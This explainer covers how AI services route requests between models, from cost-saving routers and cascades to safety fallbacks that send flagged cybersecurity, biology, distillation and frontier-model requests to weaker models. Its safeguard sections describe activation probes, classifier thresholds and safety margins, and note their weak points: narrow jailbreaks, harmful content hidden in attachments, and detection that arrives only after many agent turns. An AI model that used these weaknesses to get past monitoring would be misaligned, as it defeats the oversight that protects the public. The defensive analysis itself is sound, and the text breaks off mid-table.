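# Automated model routers: how AI services decide which model or capability tier answers a request

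## What a model router decides

A model router is the component of an AI service that decides which model, or which version of a model, answers a request. Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both added an automatic routing step to their chat services, ChatGPT and Claude. The model named on the screen often writes the reply, as users usually assume, but the reply may also come from a cheaper model, a slower and more careful one, a less capable one, or the same model under different restrictions.

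### Models, requests and classifiers

The models here are large language models, programs that produce text and whose behaviour depends on their weights, the many numbers set during training. A request is everything that reaches the model in one turn, which is usually more than what someone typed. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists saved memory, web search results, files and material from connected services among the things the company's automated checks read. The requested model is the one the user or developer picked. The answering model is the one that wrote the reply, and it is the same as the requested model when there is no router.

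Many routers depend on a classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts requests or answers into categories such as allowed and restricted. The classifier typically produces a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a request is flagged. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a research survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), describes designs ranging from simple threshold rules, which need no training, to systems that keep adjusting their choices while in use. Moslem and Kelleher note that many services combine several mechanisms.

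At any threshold, the classifier flags some harmless requests (false positives) and misses some harmful ones (false negatives). Because harmful requests are rare, most of the flagged requests can be harmless. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 biology questions are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then stops about 500 harmless questions along with the 9 dangerous ones. A higher threshold would stop fewer harmless questions but might let more dangerous ones through.

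Operators sometimes want a low threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August post about its Claude Fable 5 model, describes a safety margin, a band of very probably harmless requests that the classifier flags anyway so that fewer dangerous ones slip past. Anthropic counts requests inside the margin as false positives in that post, but its *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 applies the term only to uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which would give a lower error rate on the same traffic. The broad sense is more natural for users, who can't tell a deliberate block from an accidental one. "Misrouting" is a narrower term for sending a request to a model other than the one intended under the router's own rule.

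### Product names and models

A single product name can cover several models, as GPT-5 did when OpenAI launched it in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical report that accompanied the release, lists a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that picks between them, and a mini version of each model that takes over once a user reaches the usage limit.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two names for one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes them as two configurations with the same underlying weights but different safeguards. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public in June 2026, runs alongside classifiers that look for certain risky subjects. When a classifier flags a request, the service usually sends it to an Opus model that is less capable in those subjects, a step called a fallback, instead of refusing it. Mythos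 5 has some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it first to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software.

Even the name "Mythos 5" covers more than one set of safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic described a version for the software defenders without the cybersecurity safeguards and another, to follow soon afterwards, for selected biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

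Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, its fallback at launch. Similar scores are expected because Opus 4.8 answers most of those tasks. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A benchmark result for Fable 5 therefore measures the whole service, and in some subjects it reveals little about the Fable 5 model itself.

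Anthropic kept the split for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share identical weights. The fallback model can change even when the name of the model a user selects does not. At launch, biology requests that Fable 5 did not answer went to Opus 4.8. They now go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, while requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version, lists the same two fallbacks.

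### How routers differ

Much of the research concerns judging how difficult a query is, with the aim of saving money. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, describe the premise as sending each query to the cheapest model that can answer it correctly. The router therefore has to estimate how hard a question is, often before any model has tried it. Moslem and Kelleher list the usual clues, including text length, rare words and complicated syntax, along with trained classifiers and language models that act as judges. RouteLLM, one of the systems they survey, learns from people's votes between pairs of answers to estimate the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one on a given question.

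Other routers base the choice on the subject of the request. Anthropic's classifiers for the Fable models cover offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, and distillation, the extraction of a model's abilities to train a competing one. A router can also take the user's wellbeing into account. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected.

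Some systems assess the person rather than the message. OpenAI rolled out one of these in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). It estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as general topics of conversation, the times of day when the person uses the service, and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Trusted access programmes instead use verified identity to give vetted people or organisations models with fewer restrictions. Both kinds of system assign an account to a capability tier, which determines the models and restrictions that apply to it.

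Real products combine these grounds. The GPT-5 router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user. Anthropic says it is working "account trust signals" into its subject classifiers.

Routing decisions also differ in when they are made. A router can choose a model before any answer is generated. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and a larger one takes over only if that answer looks inadequate. Anthropic's classifiers can also stop an answer partway through, in which case the customer still pays for the text that has already appeared. Some decisions apply to the whole account before a message arrives and stay in force until changed. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking skills, it began with account-level checks. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for developers,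 the company plans to move to checks on single requests in most cases.

A router can send a request to a less capable model or to one better suited to it. OpenAI moves suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, and sends distressed users to a reasoning model that followed safety guidelines more consistently in OpenAI's own tests. A service can also keep the same model and change the safeguards. OpenAI describes its teen setting as extra limits on sensitive content and some features, and does not mention a different model.

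The service can also block a request without providing a substitute answer. Anthropic does this with attempts to extract Opus 5's internal reasoning. Its launch plan for Fable 5, however, was to send suspected distillation to Opus 4.8, so one company can treat the same suspicion differently on two models. OpenAI's developer documentation describes an error code, `cyber_policy`, that software receives after the company has temporarily revoked access over suspicious activity.

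### One message, several paths

A user might write, "My ferritin came back at 9. Should I be worried?" Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and 9 is low.

A router that goes by difficulty would probably send a short, common question to a small, cheap model. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI said that adding "think hard about this" to a ChatGPT prompt could bring in the reasoning model, and that users who had reached their usage limit would get a mini model whatever they asked. In a cascade, a larger model would receive the question only if the small model's reply scored badly. Actual routing is less predictable than the principle of matching models to difficulty suggests. Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers and found at most a weak correlation between how hard a question was and how strong a model it went to.

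Where a subject router sends a question can depend on the date. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a question about a blood test would quite likely have gone to Opus 4.8. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier. It lists interpreting lab results among the everyday questions that should now fall back far less often, and reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own testing. Fable 5 would probably answer the blood test question itself today. Opus 5 would too, because Anthropic gave it no biology fallback.

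If the user then attaches a toxicology paper, the classifier reads that too. Toxicology is still on the restricted list, so the request may go to Opus 5 even though the typed words have not changed. Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the reply with the name of the model that answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the classifier may then flag the conversation again because it still contains the paper. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use the API, the interface for other companies' software, get a second model only if they configured one beforehand.

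If the message instead ends with "I can't cope with this any more", OpenAI's system may detect acute distress and send it to a reasoning model, even though the medical question is still easy.

The user's account can also affect how the same question is handled. If OpenAI's age prediction has placed the user under 18, the ferritin question would probably get much the same answer, but a follow-up about an extreme diet might not, since the teen setting reduces content that promotes unhealthy dieting. An adult wrongly placed under 18 can reverse this with a selfie or an identity document. At Anthropic, a follow-up about the toxicology of iron compounds might go to a fallback model for an ordinary user of Fable 5 but be answered by Fable 5 for a laboratory in the company's life sciences verification programme. If OpenAI had moved a programmer's whole account from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 over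 suspected hacking, even the ferritin question would presumably go to GPT-5.2.

### Dates

- From 2023: researchers, Jitkrittum and colleagues among them, publish work on routing rules that weigh a model's predicted accuracy against its predicted cost.
- August 2025: OpenAI launches GPT-5 with a router between a fast model and a reasoning model.
- September 2025: OpenAI announces the routing of conversations that show acute distress.
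- February 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex and reroutes suspicious cybersecurity traffic to GPT-5.2.
- June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for restricted subjects.
- July 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5, which falls back to Opus 4.8 on some offensive cybersecurity requests.

### Five views

There are five main views on how AI services should route requests. Some people think a strong model is wasted on easy questions and want each request to go to the cheapest model that can handle it. Others would route for safety, sending dangerous subjects to a weaker model. They accept that the router will misjudge some requests, because this lets a service release a powerful model at all. A third group would route by who is asking, since the same question about a toxin can come from a pharmacologist or someone planning a poisoning. A fourth thinks the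 service should tell users about every switch and let them choose whether to accept it. A fifth would drop the router and use one good model for everything.

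## The case for sending each request to the cheapest adequate model

Many of the requests people send to a chat service are easy, such as shortening a paragraph or halving a recipe. A model that can do research mathematics won't halve a recipe any better than a small model, but it will cost more and often take longer. Supporters of routing by difficulty conclude that using the strong model for such requests wastes the service's money and its users' time.

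The price gap between models can be very large. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* estimates that a standard seat allows 5 to 45 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's strongest models, and 250 to 2,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model listed. One Astra message therefore uses about as much of the allowance as 45 or 50 Luna messages. These figures apply to Work and Codex, ChatGPT's tools for longer office and coding tasks, and an allowance isn't an exact measure of what a model costs to run. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a router could choose the wrong model fairly often and still save money.

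Many users would struggle to choose a model themselves because they don't know which one suits which question, or that there is more than one. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ChatGPT's old menu of models a "very confusing mess". Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that routing also lets a company keep using older models it has already paid to train, since their knowledge of settled facts doesn't go out of date. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI software company Anyscale, added that a company can upgrade one model in a routed system without disturbing the rest.

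These savings go to the operator first. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee benefits only if the operator passes on some of the savings through higher usage limits or a lower price, or if the subscriber values the cheaper model's speed.

### Predicting and escalating

A predictive router chooses between a cheap model and a strong one before either has answered, so only one of them runs. Its designers collect past questions and record how well each model answered them. They then train a small model on that record to estimate the chance that the cheap model's answer to a new question will be good enough. If the estimate is above the operator's threshold, the router sends the question to the cheap model. Otherwise, it sends the question to the strong one.

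A cascade sends every request to the cheap model first. A second component then scores the answer, using a small trained model, the cheap model's own confidence or, for code, a set of tests. If the score is high enough, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the cascade discards it and the strong model starts afresh. Scoring the answer gives the cascade better evidence than the request alone, because a bad answer is usually easier to recognise than a request that will produce one. When an answer is discarded, the operator still pays for it, and the user waits for both models to run in turn.

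Suppose the strong model costs 10 units per request and the cheap one costs 1, and that 30% of requests end up with the strong model. The average cost with a predictive router is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units.

The cascade pays 1 unit on every request and another 10 on the 30% that it escalates:

1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units.

The strong model alone would cost 10, so both designs save 60% or slightly more. The cascade costs the same as the predictive router if seeing the draft lets it escalate 27% of requests instead of 30%, and it saves nothing once it escalates 90%. These figures exclude the cost of the router or scorer itself, which is trivial for a small classifier but can be substantial for a large language model acting as judge.

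Any router can save money by sending fewer requests to the strong model, but choosing which ones to send is hard. The cost is 3.7 units however well the router chooses its 30%. Suppose the cheap model would fail on exactly 30% of requests and the strong model on none. A perfect router sends that 30% to the strong model, and nobody gets a bad answer. A router that picks its 30% at random leaves 21% of all requests with a bad answer.

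### FrugalGPT, RouteLLM and their successors

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built an early cascade of language models. They used labelled examples to learn which models to try, in what order, and how high an answer had to score before the cascade stopped. A small language model scored the answers. On three datasets, the cascade matched the best single model and cost 59% to 98% less. All three tasks had short answers that were plainly right or wrong, such as whether a news headline reported a rise in the gold price. Essays and personal advice are much harder to score.

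In *RouteLLM*, Ong and colleagues (2024) built predictive routers that chose between a strong model, a version of GPT-4, and a cheap one, the open model Mixtral 8x7B. They trained the routers on human votes from the website Chatbot Arena. In some tests the routers more than halved the cost with little loss of quality. But on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, routers trained on the votes alone did about as well as chance. Adding a modest number of similar exam questions to the training data improved them a great deal. A router may therefore be good at the kind of question it was trained on and nearly useless on another kind, which is a problem for a public chat service, where people can ask about anything.

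Later designs address some of these weaknesses. Companies replace their models every few months, so a router trained on the old ones can become outdated. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2025) describes each model by its record on a fixed sample of questions, which lets a router add a new model without retraining. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2025) combines the two basic designs in a system that picks a first model, evaluates its answer, and then either stops or chooses another model to run. The paper identifies accurate estimates of answer quality as the critical factor in whether any such system works. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) uses a language model as the router, which can consult several other models before it answers.

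Jiaxuan You told Goldman that the idea of routing is intuitive but that "making it really work is very nontrivial", comparing the effort to building Amazon's recommendation system. The 2026 benchmark LLMRouterBench supports his view, as it found that several recent routers could not reliably beat a simple baseline.

### The router in GPT-5

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience on 7 August 2025 with GPT-5, whose fast model succeeded GPT-4o and whose reasoning model succeeded o3. The router chose between them based on cues in the conversation, such as its complexity. OpenAI said it kept training the router on signals from real use: when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

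These signals are sensible, but they can miss wrong answers. A user who gets a fluent wrong answer from the fast model may well be satisfied with it, and so neither switch models nor rate it poorly. Measured correctness would catch the mistake, but only on questions with a known right answer. For much of what people ask a chatbot, the router would therefore have been learning mainly from what pleased users.

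In OpenAI's own tests without web search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning model answered 55% correctly and the fast model 46%. The mini version of the reasoning model, one of the stand-ins for users over their limit, answered 22% correctly. But it gave fewer wrong answers, 26% against 40% for the full reasoning model and 47% for the fast model, because it declined to answer far more often. Whether the mini model is adequate depends on whether the user prefers no answer to a wrong one, which a router usually can't tell from the question.

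ChatGPT normally has web search switched on, which probably narrows these gaps. Developers could call the reasoning models directly through the API. OpenAI also presented the arrangement as temporary and said it planned to combine the models into one "in the near future".

The router changed which models people used. Shortly after the launch, Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of the two main paid plans at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* repeats those figures. The low starting figures are good evidence that people had rarely picked the reasoning model themselves. The figures don't measure how many of the extra uses led to a better answer.

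Altman's percentages also show the router raising costs. The worked example calculates the saving against a service that uses the strong model for everything, but ChatGPT had never done that, and most free users had already been getting the cheap model. If the percentages were shares of requests, then at the example's prices the average cost would have risen from about 1.1 units to 1.6 for a free user, and from 1.6 to nearly 3.2 for a Plus subscriber. The real prices were surely different, but sending more traffic to the more expensive model raises the total cost at any prices.

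### A broken switch and a missing model

GPT-5's launch went badly. Altman admitted that the automatic switcher had broken and that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (Information Age, 2025). Users saw only one name on the screen, so they had no good way to tell a faulty router from a poor model, and they judged GPT-5 by whatever answers they got. Jiaxuan You told Goldman he suspected, but couldn't confirm, that the router also sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other.

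OpenAI had also removed its older models from the menu that day, which caused much of the anger. Some people were attached to GPT-4o's warm, flattering manner, and a moderator of a Reddit community for people in relationships with AI models told Information Age that members were "freaking out". Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users depended on in their work. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, first for Plus subscribers and then as a standard menu option for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

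OpenAI also gave users back some control over the router by letting them choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* describes a temporary limit of 3,000 Thinking messages a week, after which ChatGPT switched to the mini version. Some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to move expensive requests onto cheap models. Altman's figures suggest that users as a whole got more reasoning than before, but the suspicion was understandable. OpenAI had at first sharply cut paying customers' reasoning quota, so a heavy o3 user could easily have ended up with less reasoning even as the average rose.

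The router's share of the blame is hard to separate from that week's other problems. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, thought the main trouble was that GPT-5 didn't feel like much of an advance on GPT-4. The episode is strong evidence that people want to keep a model they know and that a routing fault can damage the reputation of every model behind the router, but it is weaker evidence about how a working router would have fared.

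OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after confirming the date on 29 January. OpenAI said only around 0.1% of daily users still chose the model, according to Mint's *End of the road for GPT-4o and GPT-5* (2026). That percentage probably understates the demand, since OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, who are a minority of daily users.

### Free users lose the router

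On 11 December 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, to the reasoning model. They got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model at the time, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. The change was meant "to maximise choice", according to the release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. OpenAI told the magazine WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved. It also defended the change by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks.

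The Decoder reports that a source familiar with the matter gave WIRED a less flattering account, in which the reasoning models could take minutes to answer, people didn't like waiting, and the number of daily users suffered. Cost was another likely motive. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, gives that motive, although OpenAI's stated reasons didn't include it.

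The stated reason and the leaked one are compatible. People who leave because an answer takes three minutes prefer the standard chat experience, and they may be right about their own needs, since a slightly better answer to a casual question isn't worth a long wait. If so, the router's standard for an "adequate" answer was wrong for them because it counted correctness and left out time. The appeal to choice is less convincing, because free users could already choose the reasoning model before August 2025, and fewer than 1 in 100 used it. By removing automatic switching, OpenAI in effect decided that nearly all of them would get the fast model for nearly everything.

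If a company would otherwise give everyone the cheap model, a router adds to its costs instead of reducing them. The extra expense is justified only if users notice and value the better answers. OpenAI evidently concluded that it was not justified for people paying little or nothing.

### Which ChatGPT plans still choose automatically

Subscribers on plans above Go kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it from the main menu to a settings panel as "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). Under the later GPT-5.5, users could still turn it on or off there, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list the change without giving a reason.

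The table is current as of late November 2026 and draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, and its guide to the Business plan.

| Plan | Does ChatGPT add reasoning automatically? | How users get more reasoning themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | Select Think, which runs on the same small model, Luna |
| Plus and Pro | No | Pick a thinking level from the menu |
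| Business | Yes; a setting called "Higher intelligence" controls it | Pick a thinking level from the menu |
| Enterprise and Edu | Only in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing | Pick a thinking level, if the administrator allows it |

Business is now the only ordinary plan on which ChatGPT automatically uses more reasoning when a question seems to need it. This may count against the user's limited reasoning allowance even when the menu shows Instant, so a Business user can use it up without choosing to.

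Some automatic switching remains on other plans, for reasons unrelated to how difficult a request is. On the $200 Pro plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium level. When a subscriber runs out of Thinking messages, ChatGPT may continue with another model. OpenAI also kept automatic switching for safety purposes when it retired the rest for Plus and Pro. The company's own guides can be inconsistent about which model is answering. OpenAI announced in October that Free and Go would use GPT-6 Luna, but was still listing GPT-5.6 Luna for those plans in late November.

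OpenAI has largely carried out its 2025 plan to merge the models, at least for paying users of ordinary chat. When they select GPT-6, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, handles every level from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro level uses a different one. The remaining decision is how long that one model should think. OpenAI has also tried to make the levels feel alike, and says in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that moving to higher effort should feel like the same model taking extra time. GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still thinking, which should make slow reasoning easier to tolerate. Both changes ease complaints about the 2025 router, so the case for automatic selection may be better now than when OpenAI gave it up.

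### Automatic selection in other products

Microsoft and xAI adopted automatic selection at about the same time as OpenAI. In August 2025, Microsoft added a "Smart" mode, built on GPT-5, to its Copilot assistant, and xAI added an Auto mode to its Grok chatbot. Both follow the original ChatGPT pattern, in which the user pays a flat fee or nothing and the operator pays for each answer.

The economics are different when the customer pays by use, because the customer keeps the savings. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has offered Intelligent Prompt Routing since 2025. It predicts how well each of two models from the same family would answer a request and picks between them, and Amazon advertised savings of up to 30%. A business that would otherwise send every request to the larger model is in the position the worked example describes.

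In September 2025, GitHub, the software-hosting company owned by Microsoft, added an Auto option to its coding assistant. It chose a model largely according to which ones had spare capacity, and paying subscribers who used it were charged 10% less against their monthly allowance. The discount gives users a reason to accept a model they didn't pick, which ChatGPT's flat-fee subscribers never had.

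## The case for a strong model with a weaker fallback

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to a limited group of organisations that defend critical software, and said it hoped to offer the same capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

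The weaker fallback was central to that release. Few requests to an AI service involve hacking or virology, so a developer that can identify dangerous requests and send them to a weaker model can let the strong model answer the rest. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The share varied widely between users, since a virologist would have met the fallback constantly.

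People whose requests trigger a classifier are also better off than they would be if the requests were simply blocked, because they still get an answer. At launch, that answer came from Opus 4.8, which until then had been Anthropic's most capable public model. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

Anthropic argued in August that the fallback also saved time, because holding Fable 5 back until its biology classifier was more precise would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos, so users annoyed that 5% of the time they get Opus should compare that with getting Opus all of the time.

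This comparison is fair if the developer would have withheld the model. Outsiders can't be sure of that, though Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months. The comparison is less persuasive for people who work in the restricted fields. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research, and a biologist who tries it anyway gets roughly what Opus already offered, but with interruptions.

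### How Fable 5 checks a request

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the cybersecurity check as a probe followed by a classifier. The probe screens all traffic using the model's activations, the numbers Fable 5 calculates internally as it processes text. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate language model trained as a classifier decides whether to block it, based partly on the probe's result.

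A probe needs little extra compute because it uses activations the main model already calculates. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks, tested a linear probe built on an earlier Claude model, both alone and together with classifiers that read the text. The probe and one small text classifier together performed better than a combination of text classifiers that needed more compute, probably because the probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, while two text classifiers more often missed the same jailbreak.

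Suppose the probe flags 1,000 of 10,000 harmless requests, and the text classifier then clears 950 of those. Only 50 requests go to a weaker model unnecessarily, and the more expensive classifier runs on just a tenth of the traffic. The design's weak point is that the text classifier never checks a harmful request that the probe misses. The probe therefore needs a low threshold, which leaves more false alarms for the classifier to clear.

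To train its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about hacking, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks from automated red-teamers (AI systems that try to defeat the safeguards). It gave extra weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps, since widespread abuse would depend on such tasks.

A long task can run for a while before it looks dangerous. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, which gives a model up to 300 turns to exploit a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. 10a Labs, a company that attacked very similar safeguards for Anthropic, found that the classifiers reacted to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared.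 Fable 5 can therefore do some work before the fallback begins. An attacker may not gain much from that work, since Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests with the blocks in place, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the blocks.

The checks also cover files, saved memory and search results, because otherwise a user could put the dangerous question in an attachment. But this means that a web page Fable 5 looked up by itself can also switch the user to the weaker model.

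### The restricted subjects

Offensive cybersecurity, one of the four restricted subjects, includes building exploits, malware and attack tools. Anthropic says Fable 5 can help with routine security work, but warns users to expect high fallback rates for that work.

Biology is hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts because the same experiment can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block for Fable 5 because it was worried about well-resourced groups and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus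 used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, without any training for the task.

Anthropic restricts distillation because a competitor could use Fable 5's answers to train a model of nearly the same ability and release it without similar safeguards. It also restricts some work on frontier language models, including designing the chips and distributed computing systems used in training. Anthropic (2026) explains in the system card that it does not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. Anthropic first handled this work with a hidden safeguard but switched to a visible fallback within 48 hours.

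The safety case is weaker for the last two subjects. An outsider can test whether Fable 5 writes better exploits than Opus, but would find it hard to measure the harm done by helping a rival laboratory. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in not helping rivals. Mowshowitz suspects that the motives are both safety and commercial, and considers the restriction legitimate either way.

The table shows which model takes over, according to Anthropic's help pages and its launch post for Fable 5.

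| Subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Distillation | An Opus model (4.8 at launch) | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Anthropic matches safeguards to what each model can do. Opus 5 needs no biology fallback because it is worse than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so it received classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Opus 5 can't serve as the fallback for hacking requests because it has its own cybersecurity classifiers, which would probably send those requests on to Opus 4.8. As models improve, those used as fallbacks may come to need fallbacks of their own.

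### In the apps and through the API

Anthropic's apps rerun a flagged request on the fallback model, which answers from then on unless the user switches back. Anthropic advises editing the earlier message before retrying to avoid triggering the classifier again. If the fallback's own safeguards also block the request, the user gets no answer.

The API runs no fallback by default. It blocks the request and returns a reason for the refusal, including a machine-readable category. Developers can write their own code to try another model, or ask Anthropic in advance to run a fallback on its servers and record the switch in the response. In a few other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and developers can't turn it off, but the service reports each switch as an event.

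The different defaults make sense because someone chatting usually wants an answer from whichever model can give one, while a company that has tested its product with Fable 5 may prefer an error to an answer from a model it hasn't tested. But developers have to prepare for the block, because it arrives with status code 200, the web's standard code for success. A program that checks only this code could treat a blocked request as completed.

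Each answer from a fallback model costs the normal price for that model. Anthropic also gives a credit for the extra cost of having a second model read the conversation from the beginning.

### OpenAI moves away from automatic fallback

OpenAI used a fallback four months before Anthropic released Fable 5. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, which it defines as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. A model might do that by attacking reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish, or by automatically finding and exploiting important flaws.

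OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents the classification as a precaution. The model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, but the tests were too artificial to show that it could succeed against real, defended systems. Its measured lead over the previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was also modest. The two did equally well on professional hacking puzzles, and the newer model scored 90% against 87% on a test of exploiting known web flaws. Its advantage was that it performed more consistently over longer operations.

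OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. For less clear cases, automated monitors rerouted traffic flagged as high-risk to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. At first, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line tool notified users of the switch, although developers could check their API logs to see which model had answered.

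OpenAI described a different procedure for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The family has three models, from most to least capable: Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol and Terra run with classifiers that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does, and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. According to OpenAI's help page, a flagged request in Codex waits for an additional automated check. If the answer passes, the model the user chose continues it. Otherwise the user sees a message that the content can't be shown.

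While waiting, the user may get the option to retry with Luna, which is faster and doesn't use the extra check. OpenAI says this control never switches models without telling the user. It offered the option because the new safeguards were bound to frustrate people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. An account with many recent suspicious requests may temporarily face the check on every request to Sol or Terra, even those about other subjects.

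Harmless users can be better off with the extra check than with a fallback, because they wait a little longer but still get the strong model's answer. If the check goes wrong, though, they get no answer unless they choose Luna. Luna isn't an especially safe choice, because OpenAI treats it as High in both cybersecurity and biology, as it does Sol and Terra.

For the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes errors and a temporary loss of access to the specialised cybersecurity models, but no substitute model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra itself so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Automated checks also run alongside the model, and Notebookcheck reports that they will sometimes slow down harmless work.

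A developer can therefore release a strong model publicly without an automatic fallback if it is willing to run more expensive checks or leave some users without an answer.

### The safety margin and the four kinds of cyber task

Fable 5 had a much larger safety margin than any earlier launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of June as the company prepared to restore the model after a suspension. A wide margin catches more harmful requests and also protects against some deliberate attacks, because many jailbreaks are narrow and get only slightly past the classifier's boundary. With a wide margin, the requests just past that boundary are mostly harmless, so an attacker needs a much better jailbreak to reach anything dangerous.

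In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories and gives long lists of examples. The table has a few of them.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
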